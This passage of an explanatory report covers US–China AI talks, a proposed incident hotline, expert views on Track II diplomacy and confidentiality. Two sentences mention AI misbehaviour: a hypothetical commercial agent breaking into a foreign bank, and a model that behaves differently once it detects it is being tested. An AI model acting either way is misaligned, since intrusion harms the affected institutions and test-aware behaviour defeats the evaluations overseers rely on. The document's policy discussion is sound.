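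*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which use different words for the subject. The Chinese text refers to an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents, while the White House refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for SI incidents. The governments probably mean the same thing, because Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the same technology. But researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official who took the American wording literally might see no duty to use the channel if an ordinary commercial agent broke into a foreign bank. Graham Webster's former colleagues at Yale and the teams at Brookings and Tsinghua have the skills to sort out such definitions.

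In October several experts discussed what the November round could achieve, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting by sharing limited information about incidents, including some already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought technical exchanges could improve safety without binding limits. They could cover, for example, how to test a model that behaves differently once it detects that it is being tested. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a template for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for it.

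In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he wanted the channel to carry rapid warnings of serious incidents, and the dialogue to cover human oversight and the assessment of advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later the talks were still pending, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) advertised a discussion of both projects for November 23. Whether the governments held their November round is unconfirmed.

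Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warns that an AI hotline could fail the way an existing crisis line did in 2023. During the dispute that year over a Chinese balloon in American airspace, the US defense secretary tried to reach his counterpart on the line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Xiao Qian would start more modestly, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

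### Confidentiality and the limits of Track II

Only governments could have set up that channel, which supports Scott Kennedy's comment to NPR that Track II cannot replace leadership. Chan made the related point that experts and officials in China need a "green light from the top" before they can engage seriously.

Lucero is more hopeful, and argues that Track II talks can make most of the progress on specific problems in AI governance. But his main example of success, cooperation against fentanyl production, fits Kennedy's argument at least as well as his own. Biden first raised the matter with Xi, and the unofficial talks produced results after the two leaders had agreed.

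Kimmel tried to measure this difference in outlook by asking seven former American officials and six people involved in Track II work to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials thought progress more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about almost every topic. A sample of thirteen people, drawn largely from one diplomat's contacts, is weak evidence, but the pattern is believable because the former officials had watched earlier agreements with China fail and the Track II participants have reason to believe in their own work.

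The participants' strongest reasons for confidentiality concern the Chinese side. Lucero writes that since Beijing's crackdown on technology companies in 2021 and 2022, few Chinese experts dare to contradict national policy in public, although they argue constantly in private. Xiao Qian wants places where researchers can disagree without harming their institutions or making their next trip abroad harder. According to Brookings, the members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue also kept quiet partly to help the two governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly.

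Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking Lucero's claim that the main conclusions of such talks usually reach policymakers in both countries. The digital economy dialogue publishes its delegates' names and its recommendations but keeps the discussion private. Xiao Qian's concern is a good reason for Yale not to name Chinese researchers who would rather stay anonymous, but a weaker reason to withhold the subjects and dates of the meetings, unless a Chinese host has asked Yale to withhold those too.
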